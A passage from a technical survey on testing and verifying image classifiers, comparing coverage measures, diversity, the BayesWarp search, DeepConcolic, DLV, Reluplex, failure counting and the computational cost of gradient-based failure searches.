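Aghababaeyan and colleagues used this definition of faults to test whether varied images reveal more of them than images with high coverage do. Their main measure of variety is geometric diversity, the squared volume defined in the first section. For example, two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 1, while two with features (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) score only 0.01. They take the logarithm because the volumes become too large for a computer to store. They also remove duplicates, since two images with identical features reduce the volume of the whole set to zero.

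The researchers first checked that geometric diversity responds to variety. They started with sets of 100 images from a single class and replaced some with images from a second class, then a third, and so on up to ten. Geometric diversity rose at each step. A simpler measure based on standard deviation rose less steadily. A third measure, based on how well the images' features compress together, hardly changed and took about an hour per set, so they dropped it.

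For the main experiment, they drew 60 random sets of test images at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images. For each set, they computed geometric diversity, seven coverage measures and the number of faults the set revealed. They then tested whether sets that ranked higher on a measure also revealed more faults. Six networks and five sizes gave 30 tests per measure.

| Measure | Significant positive correlations with faults, out of 30 |
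|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| k-multisection coverage | 5 |
| Top-k coverage | 4 |
| Surprise coverage, based on likelihood | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 |
| Boundary coverage | 2 |
| Strong activation coverage | 2 |
| Surprise coverage, based on distance | 0 |

Aghababaeyan and colleagues conclude that testers should not rely on current coverage measures to find as many faults as possible. The result for geometric diversity is consistent, but the table makes the gap look larger than it is. With 60 sets, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to count as significant, and most of the correlations for geometric diversity were not far above that. Averaged over four of the networks (the 12-layer network and the LeNets for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images), the correlation with faults was about 0.31 for geometric diversity, 0.17 for top-k coverage, 0.12 for k-multisection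 coverage and 0.09 for neuron coverage. Coverage still looks informative about faults, though less so than image diversity. Even a correlation of 0.31 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in how the sets rank on faults.

Geometric diversity may also have had a built-in advantage, because the same VGG-16 features define both the diversity of a set and the faults it reveals. Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked for one form of this bias by clustering the whole test set, including the correctly classified images, and testing whether sets that reached more clusters also revealed more faults. They found no significant positive correlation in eight tests on two networks. This makes the simplest form of the bias less likely, but a stronger check would define faults without VGG-16, for instance by counting pairs of true and wrong labels.

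The comparison also omits two coverage measures. Importance-Driven Coverage counts only the neurons that most influence the answer, and was designed to meet the objection that coverage ignores relevance. The researchers left it out because the code failed to run on several of their networks. They also left out Sign-Sign Coverage because they couldn't reproduce its published results. As *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) explains, this measure tests whether a change in one neuron's sign independently changes the sign of a neuron in the next layer.

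The networks were also weak by current standards, with accuracies between 82.93% and 88%, so they misclassified many images even in a random set of 100. Because the researchers sampled existing images instead of generating new ones, the study doesn't test how well coverage guides a search.

Geometric diversity was also usually faster to compute. Including feature extraction, it was three to five times faster than the two versions of surprise coverage. k-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage were the slowest, taking about 25 times as long as the other measures on ResNet-20. Neuron coverage and top-k coverage were faster than geometric diversity on LeNet-5. For sets of 400 images on LeNet-5, every measure took between 0.4 and 49 seconds, so the differences matter mainly when a search scores thousands of sets.

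Varied images did not reliably produce high coverage either. Geometric diversity had a significant positive correlation with a coverage measure in only 13 of 175 tests. Feature diversity and activation diversity, as defined in the first section, are therefore largely separate properties of a test set.

### Aiming at misclassifications directly

A tester might instead stop using diversity as a guide. In *Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that testing a classifier has a specific, well-defined purpose, which is to find inputs that it misclassifies, so testers should prioritize the inputs most likely to be misclassified. They derive six "directed" measures for doing this and warn that each works well only within its intended scope. In their experiments, the directed measures were consistently better at revealing errors than diversity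 measures, which were especially poor at identifying failures caused by small perturbations.

The argument is strong because a classifier gives a tester information that ordinary software usually doesn't. A programmer who doesn't know where a bug is has reason to run every line. A classifier's probabilities indicate which images it is close to getting wrong, but a coverage search ignores them. DeepGini, a method that Aghababaeyan and colleagues describe, ranks inputs higher when the network gives several classes similar probabilities. Its developers found that it revealed more misclassifications than random or coverage-based selection.

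The most likely failures may all be of one kind, however, which is a problem for a tester who wants variety. In an invented example, a network classifies three images of a 9. It gives the first two a probability of 52% for "9" and 46% for "4", and it gives the third 70% for "9" and 28% for "7". A directed ranking puts the first two at the top, but if they fail, the network will probably misclassify both as a 4. The third is harder to make fail, but more likely to add a new kind of failure.

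Wang and colleagues have a good case against using diversity as an indirect way to find errors, but it doesn't apply when the goal is to find varied errors. A tester can also select for both errors and variety. Adaptive Test Selection, a method by Gao and colleagues that Aghababaeyan and colleagues also describe, favours inputs that the network is unsure about and that differ in their patterns of output probabilities. It revealed more misclassifications than coverage-based selection or DeepGini, which suggests that some variety can help even a tester who only wants errors.

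### BayesWarp, a search that takes wrong classes in turn

Duan and colleagues combine the two aims differently. Their tool, BayesWarp, searches directly for misclassifications but gives each wrong class its own share of the budget. It begins with a saliency map, which estimates how strongly each part of the image affects the network's output. BayesWarp keeps the 10% of pixels with the highest scores, draws boxes around them and changes only the pixels inside the boxes, which may cover up to 60% of the image.

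It then takes the untried wrong class with the highest probability as its target and looks for changes that increase

$$f(x) = \lambda\,p_t(x) - (1-\lambda)\,p_y(x), \qquad \lambda = \frac{p_t(x)}{p_t(x)+p_y(x)}$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of the target class and $p_y$ that of the original class. Duan and colleagues describe $\lambda$ as an adaptive weight that gradually shifts the search from lowering the original class to raising the target. But substituting $\lambda$ into the formula gives

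$$f(x) = \frac{p_t^2 - p_y^2}{p_t + p_y} = p_t - p_y$$

The weight cancels out, leaving the difference between the two probabilities. The MultiTargeted attack uses the same idea, but with logits instead of probabilities.

BayesWarp searches without using the gradient of this difference. It divides the chosen region into a coarse grid and brightens or darkens each cell by a separate amount. A statistical model, fitted to the changes tried so far, predicts the score $\mu$ of any new change and the uncertainty $\sigma$ of that prediction. From 32 random candidates, BayesWarp tries the one with the highest $\mu + \sigma$, which favours changes whose predicted score is high or uncertain. It saves every image whose label changes and continues with the same target until that target's share of the budget runs out.

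Duan and colleagues tested BayesWarp on six networks, using 100 seeds per dataset and 10,000 mutations per seed. They compared it with Adapt and two newer neuron-guided tools, SUNTest and NSGen. For each network, the table compares one of these tools with the version of BayesWarp that found the most failures on four of the six networks.

| Network | Rival | Neuron coverage, rival and BayesWarp | Top-k coverage, rival and BayesWarp |
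|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4 | Adapt | 74.6%; 59.8% | 25.6%; 39.8% |
| LeNet-5 | Adapt | 73.8%; 59.5% | 25.0%; 38.6% |
| VGG-16 | NSGen | 69.4%; 54.6% | 21.6%; 36.1% |
| ResNet-18 | NSGen | 67.8%; 54.8% | 19.5%; 38.5% |
| VGG-19 | NSGen | 55.4%; 41.9% | 28.5%; 42.7% |
| ResNet-50 | NSGen | 40.8%; 29.7% | 10.0%; 20.3% |

BayesWarp reached fewer neurons than its rivals on every network, yet it found more distinct wrong labels than they did on the MNIST and ImageNet networks. On the CIFAR-10 networks, it found more than SUNTest and at least about as many as NSGen. So the tools with higher neuron coverage did not find more kinds of failure. BayesWarp did have higher top-k coverage on every network, so the experiment may count against only neuron coverage, not coverage in general. But BayesWarp doesn't aim for top-k coverage, which may have risen simply because the failures were more varied.

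The researchers also measured how many decision-critical neurons each tool reached. They rate a neuron's importance by

$$\text{Imp}(n) = \left|\,\frac{\partial s_c(x)}{\partial a_n}\cdot a_n(x)\right|$$

where $a_n$ is the neuron's activation and $s_c$ the probability of the predicted class. A neuron with a high output scores near zero if changing that output would hardly affect the answer. The neurons in the top 10% of their layer count as critical. BayesWarp reached 37.4% of these on LeNet-4, and Adapt reached 17.0%. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison may favour their tool, because saliency maps use a similar notion of importance. It therefore adds little to the argument that ordinary coverage counts the wrong neurons.

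### The access BayesWarp needs

BayesWarp needs gradients once per seed, to make the saliency map. One version also reads the activations of a convolutional layer. After that, the search uses only class probabilities. Duan and colleagues ran a version without the map. That version can change any part of the image, so it needs no white-box access.

| Network | Distinct wrong labels with the saliency map | Distinct wrong labels without it |
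|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| LeNet-5 | 5.2 | 4.3 |
| VGG-16 | 8.1 | 6.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| VGG-19 | 799.1 | 214.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 763.3 | 192.8 |

Without gradients, the search found 0.9 to 1.6 fewer labels on the networks with ten classes and about three quarters fewer on ImageNet. Some of that drop may come from the grid, since the same number of cells has to cover a larger area when the search isn't confined to the boxes.

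The ImageNet totals probably count wrong labels across all 100 seeds rather than per photograph, though the paper doesn't make this clear. In a separate comparison, AutoAttack reached 317.2 wrong labels on ResNet-50, even though its targeted attacks aim at only nine classes per image. If the totals do cover all the seeds, eight new labels per photograph would be enough to reach 800.

Duan and colleagues also tested a version of the tool that replaces the statistical model with random choices. On all six networks, the number of failures they report for this version is 5.0% of the full tool's, exact to the last printed digit. Six separate measurements would be very unlikely to agree so closely. The figures for random choices therefore need independent confirmation, and the label counts also call for caution because they come from the same set of experiments.

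Aghababaeyan et al. and Duan et al. tested only image classifiers. Applying geometric diversity to text would require a different source of features, and Duan et al. warn that saliency maps may behave differently on other kinds of data. These results are therefore weak evidence about coverage in language models. The survey in the previous section lists only one measure for transformers.

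## Exhaustive search in the strict sense

BayesWarp, Adapt and the other tools described so far can find failures, but they can't show that none remain. The methods in this section try to determine whether any input in a chosen region makes the network fail, or to count all the inputs that do. They need the full weights because they treat the network as a system of equations instead of only running it on individual inputs.

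### Activation patterns

A ReLU neuron adds a constant to the weighted sum of its inputs. The neuron is on if the result is zero or more, and off if the result is negative, in which case ReLU replaces it with 0. An activation pattern lists which hidden neurons are on and which are off for a given input.

While the pattern stays the same, each neuron either always passes its sum on or always outputs zero, so the logits are linear functions of the pixels. The pattern changes only where some neuron's sum crosses zero. These crossings divide the input space into pieces, and the network is linear on each.

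In an invented example, an image has two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with values from 0 to 10. Three hidden neurons compute these sums:

$$A = x_1 - 4, \qquad B = x_2 - 4, \qquad C = x_1 + x_2 - 12$$

After ReLU turns negative sums into 0, the network computes the score $1 + A + B - 3C$. It outputs "9" if the score is positive and "4" otherwise. Every image in the square is a 9, so any output of "4" is a failure.

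| A | B | C | Where the pattern occurs | Score | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Off | Both pixels below 4 | $1$ | None |
| On | Off | Off | $x_1 \ge 4$, $x_2 < 4$, sum below 12 | $x_1 - 3$ | None |
| Off | On | Off | $x_1 < 4$, $x_2 \ge 4$, sum below 12 | $x_2 - 3$ | None |
| On | On | Off | Both at least 4, sum below 12 | $x_1 + x_2 - 7$ | None |
| On | Off | On | $x_1 \ge 4$, $x_2 < 4$, sum at least 12 | $33 - 2x_1 - 3x_2$ | None |
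| Off | On | On | $x_1 < 4$, $x_2 \ge 4$, sum at least 12 | $33 - 3x_1 - 2x_2$ | None |
| On | On | On | Both at least 4, sum at least 12 | $29 - 2(x_1 + x_2)$ | Sum at least 14.5 |
| Off | Off | On | Nowhere | | |

The last pattern can't occur because two pixels below 4 add up to less than 8. The other seven pieces cover the whole square, so the table proves that the network fails exactly when the pixels add up to at least 14.5.

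Each neuron has two states, so $n$ neurons allow up to $2^n$ patterns. Far fewer occur with only two inputs, because each neuron in a single layer draws one straight line across the plane, and 300 lines make at most 45,151 pieces, one for each pattern. But a layer with at least as many inputs as neurons can produce all $2^n$ patterns, which for 300 neurons is a 91-digit number. Later layers cut the pieces further.

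Linear programming, a standard method for optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints, can check one piece quickly, but the number of pieces makes it hard to check them all.

### Concolic testing

One response is to visit only the pieces that matter for a coverage measure. Software testers have long used concolic testing, which alternates between running a program on a concrete input and solving equations for an input that would take a different path. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) adapted it to networks. A solver can target a single neuron, whereas random mutation, as *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* notes, is not guaranteed to meet a particular test objective.

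Their tool, DeepConcolic, can start from a single image. For neuron coverage, it works as follows:

1. Run the network on all saved tests and record each neuron's sum before ReLU.
2. Among the neurons that no test has switched on, pick the one that came closest, after adjusting for the typical size of sums in its layer. Take the test that brought it there.
3. Write a linear program in which every neuron in earlier layers keeps its state from that test and the chosen neuron is on.
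4. Solve for the input that meets these conditions with the smallest change.
5. Save the new input if it lies close enough to an image with a known label, and repeat.

When the search ends, DeepConcolic compares the network's answer on each saved input with its answer on the nearest labelled image, and counts any difference as a failure.

In the example above, the image (5, 5) switches on A and B and leaves C at −2. The nearest image that switches C on, measured by the largest pixel change, is (6, 6). Together, the two tests activate all three neurons, but the score at (6, 6) is 5, so the network still correctly answers "9". All the failures lie in the same piece as (6, 6), but activating every neuron requires no further test there. Even testing one image for every activation pattern could miss them.

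Step 3 can also fail when the neuron is reachable. The program fixes one combination of states in the earlier layers, and the neuron might respond only under a different one.

Sun and colleagues tested DeepConcolic on one MNIST and one CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of 12 hours on a 24-core machine. They don't give the networks' sizes. They ran it with two distance measures. The linear program handles only the first, so they used a slower optimisation method for the second.

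| Search | Neuron coverage, MNIST and CIFAR-10 | Share of adversarial examples, MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConcolic, largest pixel change ($L_\infty$) | 97.60%; 84.98% | 13.93%; 0.79% |
| DeepConcolic, number of pixels changed ($L_0$) | 95.91%; 98.63% | 0.53%; 5.59% |
| DeepXplore, best of three image rules | 82.68%; 83.25% | Not reported |

DeepConcolic covered more neurons than DeepXplore, but DeepXplore finished in seconds. On MNIST, switching from one distance metric to the other lowered coverage by less than two percentage points but cut the share of adversarial examples by a factor of 26, so coverage was again a poor predictor of the number of failures.

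In their survey, Guo and colleagues consider concolic testing limited because it represents a network's behaviour only through neuron activations. It is exhaustive over neurons at best, and Sun and colleagues themselves say that covering every activation pattern is intractable for a network of practical size.

### Searching a region layer by layer

A claim about every input in a region needs a search without gaps. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) tries to do this by replacing the region with a finite set of points. The tester chooses a region around an image in which a person would give every point the same label, and a set of small steps, called manipulations. Each step raises or lowers each selected value by a fixed amount, or leaves it unchanged. The paper's tool, DLV, applies steps to the image, then to the results, and so on until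 it leaves the region, checking the label at each point.

If no label changes, DLV repeats the search on the next layer's activations, with a region and steps that correspond to those in the previous layer. If a change in a hidden layer alters the label, a solver looks for an image that produces those activations. DLV discards the activations if no such image exists.

Huang and colleagues prove that this search finds a failure whenever the region contains one, under two conditions:

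- The search tries every allowed step from every point it reaches, and the boxes spanned by these steps cover the whole region.
- Every step is minimal, which means that no finer steps would reveal a label inside its box that differs from the labels at both ends.

Without the second condition, a step could jump over a small patch of failures and land on a correctly classified point beyond it. Pixels take whole-number values, so steps of one grey level satisfy the condition in the input layer. However, the researchers call such a search impractical. In hidden layers, they consider it intractable to determine whether the steps are minimal.

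The smallest DLV experiment shows such a gap. A network with two inputs and three hidden layers of 20 neurons decides whether a point lies above or below a curve. DLV searched the region extending 1 in each direction from the point (3.59, 1.11) by checking the eight neighbours one step away. All eight had the same label as the centre, but the region also contained points with the other label. DLV found one only after it moved to the first hidden layer and took finer steps there.

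On larger networks, DLV gives up parts of the guarantee to save time. With 150 selected values, each step has $3^{150} - 1$ possible forms, a number with 72 digits. DLV therefore divides the values into small groups, assumes that the groups act independently and searches them one at a time. It selects only the values furthest from their layer's average. It also requires the steps in one layer to match those in the previous layer only approximately, because exact matching made the steps too small to search in an acceptable time.

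| Network | Parameters | Limit on values changed | Time to find a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST classifier | 600,810 | 150 | Up to several minutes |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 1,250,858 | 500 | Seconds to 20 minutes |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138,357,544 | 20,000 | Not reported |

These runs used a laptop with 8 GB of memory. On a classifier of German traffic signs, DLV took about 20 minutes to alter an image of a stop sign so that the classifier read it as a speed limit of 30, but only seconds to do the same with a speed limit of 80.

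A "safe" verdict on the large networks provides a much weaker guarantee than the theorem. For one street sign, DLV changed up to 20,000 of the 3,211,264 values in VGG-16's second layer, found no failure and reported the image safe. For another street sign, changing 6,346 values made the network classify the image as "bird house".

DLV had no clear advantage over gradient attacks at finding failures. When it could change up to 450 values per image, it found a failure for 98% of 500 MNIST images. The fast gradient sign method was much faster and succeeded on 97.2%, though with larger perturbations. A gradient attack that changes the most influential pixels took about as long as DLV and succeeded on 99% with smaller perturbations.

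### Reluplex

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) searches for failures without sampling points. The tester specifies a region of inputs and an output that would count as a failure, and Reluplex looks for values of all the neurons that satisfy both. It either returns a failing input or reports that none exists in the region.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a common algorithm for linear programming. It gives each ReLU neuron two variables, one for the sum entering the neuron and one for its output. The output must be the larger of 0 and the sum, and all the other relations in the network are linear. Reluplex ignores the ReLU rule at first, then looks for neurons that break it and repairs them by changing one of the two variables, which may violate another constraint. If it has to repair the same neuron five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron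 on and one with it off.

It can often avoid a split by computing bounds. In the two-pixel example, a tester asks whether any image with both pixels between 5 and 7 gets the label "4". In this region, A and B lie between 1 and 3, so both neurons are always on. Only C, which lies between −2 and 2, can change state. The score is at least 3 with C off and at least 1 with C on, so the region contains no failure. The proof needed two cases instead of eight. It also covers fractional pixel values, which a search of whole-number points would miss.

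Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers. The inputs describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and the outputs are scores for five pieces of advice, such as "clear of conflict" or a strong left turn.

| Property | Result | Total time |
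|---|---|---|
| "Clear of conflict" scores below a set limit when the intruder is distant and much slower | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice in a similar situation | Failure in 35 networks, proved for 1 | 23 hours for the 35 |
| "Clear of conflict" is never the advice when the intruder is directly ahead and moving toward the aircraft | Proved for 42 networks | 8 hours |
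| With large vertical separation after "weak left", the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Failure in the one network tested | 11 hours |

Checking the first property took about 37,000 case splits per network on average, a tiny fraction of the $2^{300}$ possible patterns. Splitting on about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to fix the states of the rest.

Proof time depends heavily on the size of the region. For one input, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 per value would alter the advice, and four hours to prove the same for changes of up to 0.1. Proving such a claim for all inputs at once requires comparing two copies of the network, which doubles the number of neurons. Katz and colleagues managed this only for small networks.

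Katz and colleagues, who developed Reluplex, object that a proof by Huang and colleagues' method, DLV, holds only if the sampled points represent everything between them. Huang and colleagues reply that the benefit of handling continuous inputs is not yet clear, and that Reluplex works only with ReLU and may not scale to networks like their MNIST network, which has 630,016 ReLU nodes. Real images have whole-number pixel values, so the inputs between those values don't matter. The stronger objection is that DLV skips most of the possible whole-number images.

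Reluplex's proofs may also be wrong, because it uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Katz and colleagues monitor the rounding error and correct it when it grows, but they say this does not guarantee a correct answer.

### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also show that deciding whether a failure exists is NP-complete. This means a proposed failure is easy to check, but a method that found one quickly for every network would also solve many other hard problems quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

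Checking takes one forward pass. To show that finding is hard, the proof translates another NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It computes "not c" as $1 - c$, and it computes each clause from its three parts as

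$$y = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3))$$

The value of $y$ is 0 if all three parts are 0, and exactly 1 if at least one is 1. A last neuron adds up these values for all the clauses. The sum equals the number of clauses only if the inputs satisfy every clause, so a search for an input with that output solves the 3-SAT problem.

Inputs to a real network can also lie between 0 and 1, and an input of 0.5 for every variable would make every clause come out as 1. To prevent this, the paper adds a check on each input $x$ for a small number $\epsilon$:

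$$\max(0,\ \epsilon - x) + \max(0,\ x - 1 + \epsilon)$$

The printed proof requires the result to lie between 0 and $\epsilon$, but every $x$ from 0 to 1 satisfies that condition, so it excludes none of them. Requiring the result to equal $\epsilon$ repairs the proof, because only $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ give that value.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case. It doesn't rule out fast answers for particular networks, as the six-second proof shows.

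### Counting every failure

A single failing input doesn't show how many others exist. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) therefore ask for the violation rate, the share of a region's inputs that fail.

Counting the failing inputs in a region also shows whether any exist, but finding one failing input doesn't show how many there are. In the translation from 3-SAT, each assignment of true and false values that satisfies the 3-SAT formula corresponds to exactly one failing input, so counting the failures would also count the formula's solutions. Counting those solutions is among the hardest problems in a class called #P, and Marzari and colleagues conclude that counting failures is #P-complete.

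The exact method uses a verifier to check whether a region contains any failures and whether it contains any correct answers. A region with only correct answers counts as 0% failures, and one with only failures counts as 100%. If the region contains both, the method cuts it in half and repeats the checks on each half.

In the two-pixel example with whole-number pixels, every image with $x_1$ up to 4 gets a correct answer, because its pixels add up to at most 14. When both pixels are between 8 and 10, all nine images fail. The method can classify each of these blocks in one step, but it has to keep splitting blocks that contain both failures and correct answers. The final count is 21 failures among 121 images, or 17.4%.

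This took 196 to 234 minutes on a desktop computer for networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons. It didn't finish within 24 hours with five or ten inputs, and it also didn't finish for the ACAS Xu networks.

Marzari and colleagues therefore also propose an estimation method, CountingProVe. It samples failing inputs, cuts the region so that about half of them fall on each side, and keeps one side at random. It repeats this until the remaining region is small enough to count its failing inputs exactly. After $s$ cuts, each failing input has a $2^{-s}$ chance of being in that region, so multiplying the count by $2^s$ gives the right total on average, even if the cuts are uneven.

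To get a lower limit, CountingProVe divides the result of each run by $2^{\beta}$ and takes the lowest value from $t$ runs. The probability that this limit is too high is at most $2^{-\beta t}$. With $\beta = 0.02$, this bound is about 99% for a single run and below 1% for 350 runs. Applying the same method to the correct inputs gives an upper limit.

| Networks | Exact count | Estimate | Width of the estimated range |
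|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, 64 hidden neurons | 196 to 234 minutes | 34 to 45 minutes | About 3 points |
| Five inputs | No result in 24 hours | About 2 hours | 3.6 to 4.8 points |
| ACAS Xu, five inputs, 300 hidden neurons | No result in 24 hours | About 4 hours | 2.8 points on average |

For one ACAS Xu network, between 2.35% and 5.22% of the inputs in the region violated the second property in the Reluplex table. These violations may not be faults. Katz and colleagues also found violations of this property, but later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice.

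An estimate also can't replace a proof. For another network, the range was 0% to 2.54%, so it didn't show whether any failure exists. A yes-or-no verifier proved in 74 seconds that none does.

### How far current verifiers reach

That verifier was α,β-CROWN, which propagates bounds through the network's layers. On the same property, it found a failure in about 8 seconds on each of three ACAS Xu networks, while Reluplex had averaged 39 minutes on the networks where it found one. The two verifiers ran on different computers, so not all of the speedup comes from the algorithm.

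Verification took from six seconds to four hours on one ACAS Xu network, so the number of neurons alone doesn't determine what a verifier can handle. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, therefore compares tools on many kinds of problem. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part, with 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The teams used hardware of equal cost and couldn't change their tools' settings once the organisers had published the final tests.

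*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives the competition's goal as comparing how well verification methods scale and how fast they run. A tool can do well on both without finding varied failures.

### A proof of safety and a list of failures

A verifier can prove that no input in a specified region violates a specified property, which a gradient search cannot do. The proof covers only that region and property. If the verifier finds a violation, it returns one failing input, so a tester who wants varied failures has to run more queries.

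The tester could query the verifier separately for each wrong label. If the verifier proves that no input in the region gets that label, it rules out that failure category for the whole region, which a failed attempt by hot/cold or MultiTargeted does not. To find several failures with the same label, the tester would also have to exclude the area around each one already found, or the verifier might return a near copy. Each extra query can take as long as the first.

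A complete list doesn't guarantee variety either. In the two-pixel example, the exact count includes all 21 failing images, but each is a 9 that the network labels "4", and all of them produce the same activation pattern.

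## How the cost grows with classes, neurons, inputs and model size

The cost of a proof can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The cost of a gradient search is a product of a few numbers, so a tester can estimate it in advance:

$$T = S \times G \times I \times M \times c$$

$S$ is the number of seed inputs, $G$ the number of targets (wrong classes or neurons) the search tries for each seed, $I$ the number of steps per target, $M$ the number of networks that run at each step, and $c$ the time for one forward and one backward pass. For hot/cold on MNIST, $G$ is 9 and both $I$ and $M$ are 1, and the line search adds some forward passes. DeepXplore usually runs three networks, so its $M$ is 3.

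The number of pixels isn't a separate factor, even though the gradient contains one rate of change for each pixel.

### Why a gradient is cheap

The obvious way to find these rates is to change one pixel at a time slightly, rerun the network and compare the outputs. With $n$ pixels this takes $n+1$ forward passes, or 785 for an MNIST image. The results are also inexact. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026) notes that a very small change increases the rounding error, while a larger one makes the approximation worse.

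A backward pass avoids both problems by reusing its intermediate results. In an invented example, $f = x_1x_2x_3x_4$ and the inputs are 2, 3, 5 and 7. The forward pass computes $p = x_1x_2 = 6$, then $q = p\,x_3 = 30$, then $f = q\,x_4 = 210$. The backward pass starts at $f$ and finds how fast $f$ changes with each earlier value.

| Value | Rate at which $f$ changes | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| $x_4$ | 30 | Equals $q$ |
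| $q$ | 7 | Equals $x_4$ |
| $x_3$ | 42 | 7 × 6 |
| $p$ | 35 | 7 × 5 |
| $x_2$ | 70 | 35 × 2 |
| $x_1$ | 105 | 35 × 3 |

The forward pass takes three multiplications and the backward pass four. The backward pass uses the rate for $p$ to compute the rates for both $x_1$ and $x_2$, and this reuse saves more multiplications as the number of inputs grows. For a product of 784 inputs, the two passes together take 2,347 multiplications, while changing one input at a time and recomputing the product would take 614,655.

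Baur and Strassen proved a general version of this in 1983. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives their result as a bound for any polynomial, where computing the gradient takes at most five times as many arithmetic operations as computing the polynomial. *Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs* (2018) splits the five into one for the function itself and four for the backward pass. For each multiplication in the function, the backward pass needs two multiplications and two additions to update the rates of the two numbers multiplied.

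The original theorem doesn't cover ReLU, which has a corner at zero and so no single slope there. Software picks a value for the slope at that point, such as 0. In *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation*, Bolte, Boustany and colleagues (2022) proved that the factor of five still holds for gradients computed this way, whatever the number of inputs.

Five is an upper limit. *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* (Griewank, 2012) quotes the mathematician Phil Wolfe's 1982 observation that the ratio is usually about 1.5. For a large network, 2 is a reasonable estimate. A fully connected layer with $a$ inputs and $b$ outputs needs $ab$ multiplications in the forward pass and another $ab$ to carry the rates back. Training needs a third $ab$ to find the rates for the weights, but a search for failures does not need this step because it keeps the weights fixed.

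The multiple stays fixed as inputs grow, but each forward pass takes more computation. The Android apps that Pei and colleagues used have 545,333 features. If a detector's first layer has 200 neurons, each connected to all of these features, that layer has about 109 million weights, compared with 138 million in all of VGG-16. Searching a network with only 402 neurons can therefore take a lot of computation.

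### What the backward pass costs in memory

In the product example, the backward pass needs the values of $p$ and $q$ from the forward pass. A network's backward pass likewise needs the intermediate values from its forward pass. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) explains that software must either store these values or recompute them.

Storing the layer outputs needed to compute a gradient takes a lot of memory. VGG-16's second layer outputs 3,211,264 values per photograph, which take up 12.8 megabytes at four bytes each. For 32 photographs at once, this layer alone needs about 411 megabytes. A forward pass without a gradient can discard each layer's outputs once the next layer has used them.

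Checkpointing saves memory by storing only some of the values. For example, software might store every tenth layer of a 100-layer network and recompute the others ten at a time as the backward pass reaches them. It then holds about 20 layers' values instead of 100, but has to do roughly one extra forward pass. Griewank describes schemes in which the gradient's memory and time, each as a multiple of what the function alone needs, grow only with the logarithm of the length of the computation.

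### Why each target adds to the bill

One backward pass gives the gradient of one number, which can be a logit, a neuron's output or a weighted sum of several. A tester who wants separate gradients for 1,000 logits needs 1,000 backward passes. Griewank stresses that the cheap gradient principle has no matching "cheap Jacobian principle" for computing the Jacobian, the table of rates of change for every output with respect to every input. In general, the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of outputs.

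His example takes the sine of a weighted sum of $n$ inputs and multiplies it by each of $m$ constants. With 784 inputs and 10 outputs, computing the outputs takes about 794 multiplications. The Jacobian has 7,840 entries, and filling it in takes about as many multiplications. No method can avoid this, because the entries are generally all different and each has to be computed.

Searches for different targets that start from the same seed image can still share one forward pass and its stored values. If a forward pass and a backward pass take equally long, this nearly halves the time needed to compute one gradient for each of 999 classes. The saving lasts for only one step, because the images then differ and each needs its own forward pass.

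### Worked figures for VGG-16

Pei and colleagues report that a prediction and a gradient for VGG-16 took about 120 milliseconds per image on a GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card from 2017. The first column of times below uses this figure in the formula with one network. The second uses 12 milliseconds, a rough estimate for newer hardware that the next subsection explains.

| Search | At 120 ms per pass | At 12 ms per pass |
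|---|---|---|
| One image, 999 wrong classes, one step each | 2 minutes | 12 seconds |
| One image, 999 wrong classes, 100 steps each | 3.3 hours | 20 minutes |
| 50,000 images, 999 wrong classes, one step each | 69 days | 7 days |
| 50,000 images, 999 wrong classes, 100 steps each | 19 years | 1.9 years |
| One image, 14,888 neurons, one step each | 30 minutes | 3 minutes |

ImageNet's standard validation set has 50,000 photographs. A tester could try every wrong class on a few of them, but even one step per class would take a long time on the whole set. With DeepXplore's three networks, either search would take about three times as long if the networks were equally slow.

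Pei and colleagues point out that computing one gradient takes very little time compared with training, which can take seven days for VGG-16 on the same card. But at 120 milliseconds per pass, the one-step search over 50,000 images would take ten times as long as that training.

The number of neurons depends on what counts as one. The total of 14,888 fits VGG-16's layout if each convolutional filter counts as one neuron, although a filter outputs a grid of values. If each value counted separately, the second layer alone would have 3,211,264 neurons. At 120 milliseconds per step, taking one step for each of them would take about four and a half days per image.

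### Batching and newer hardware

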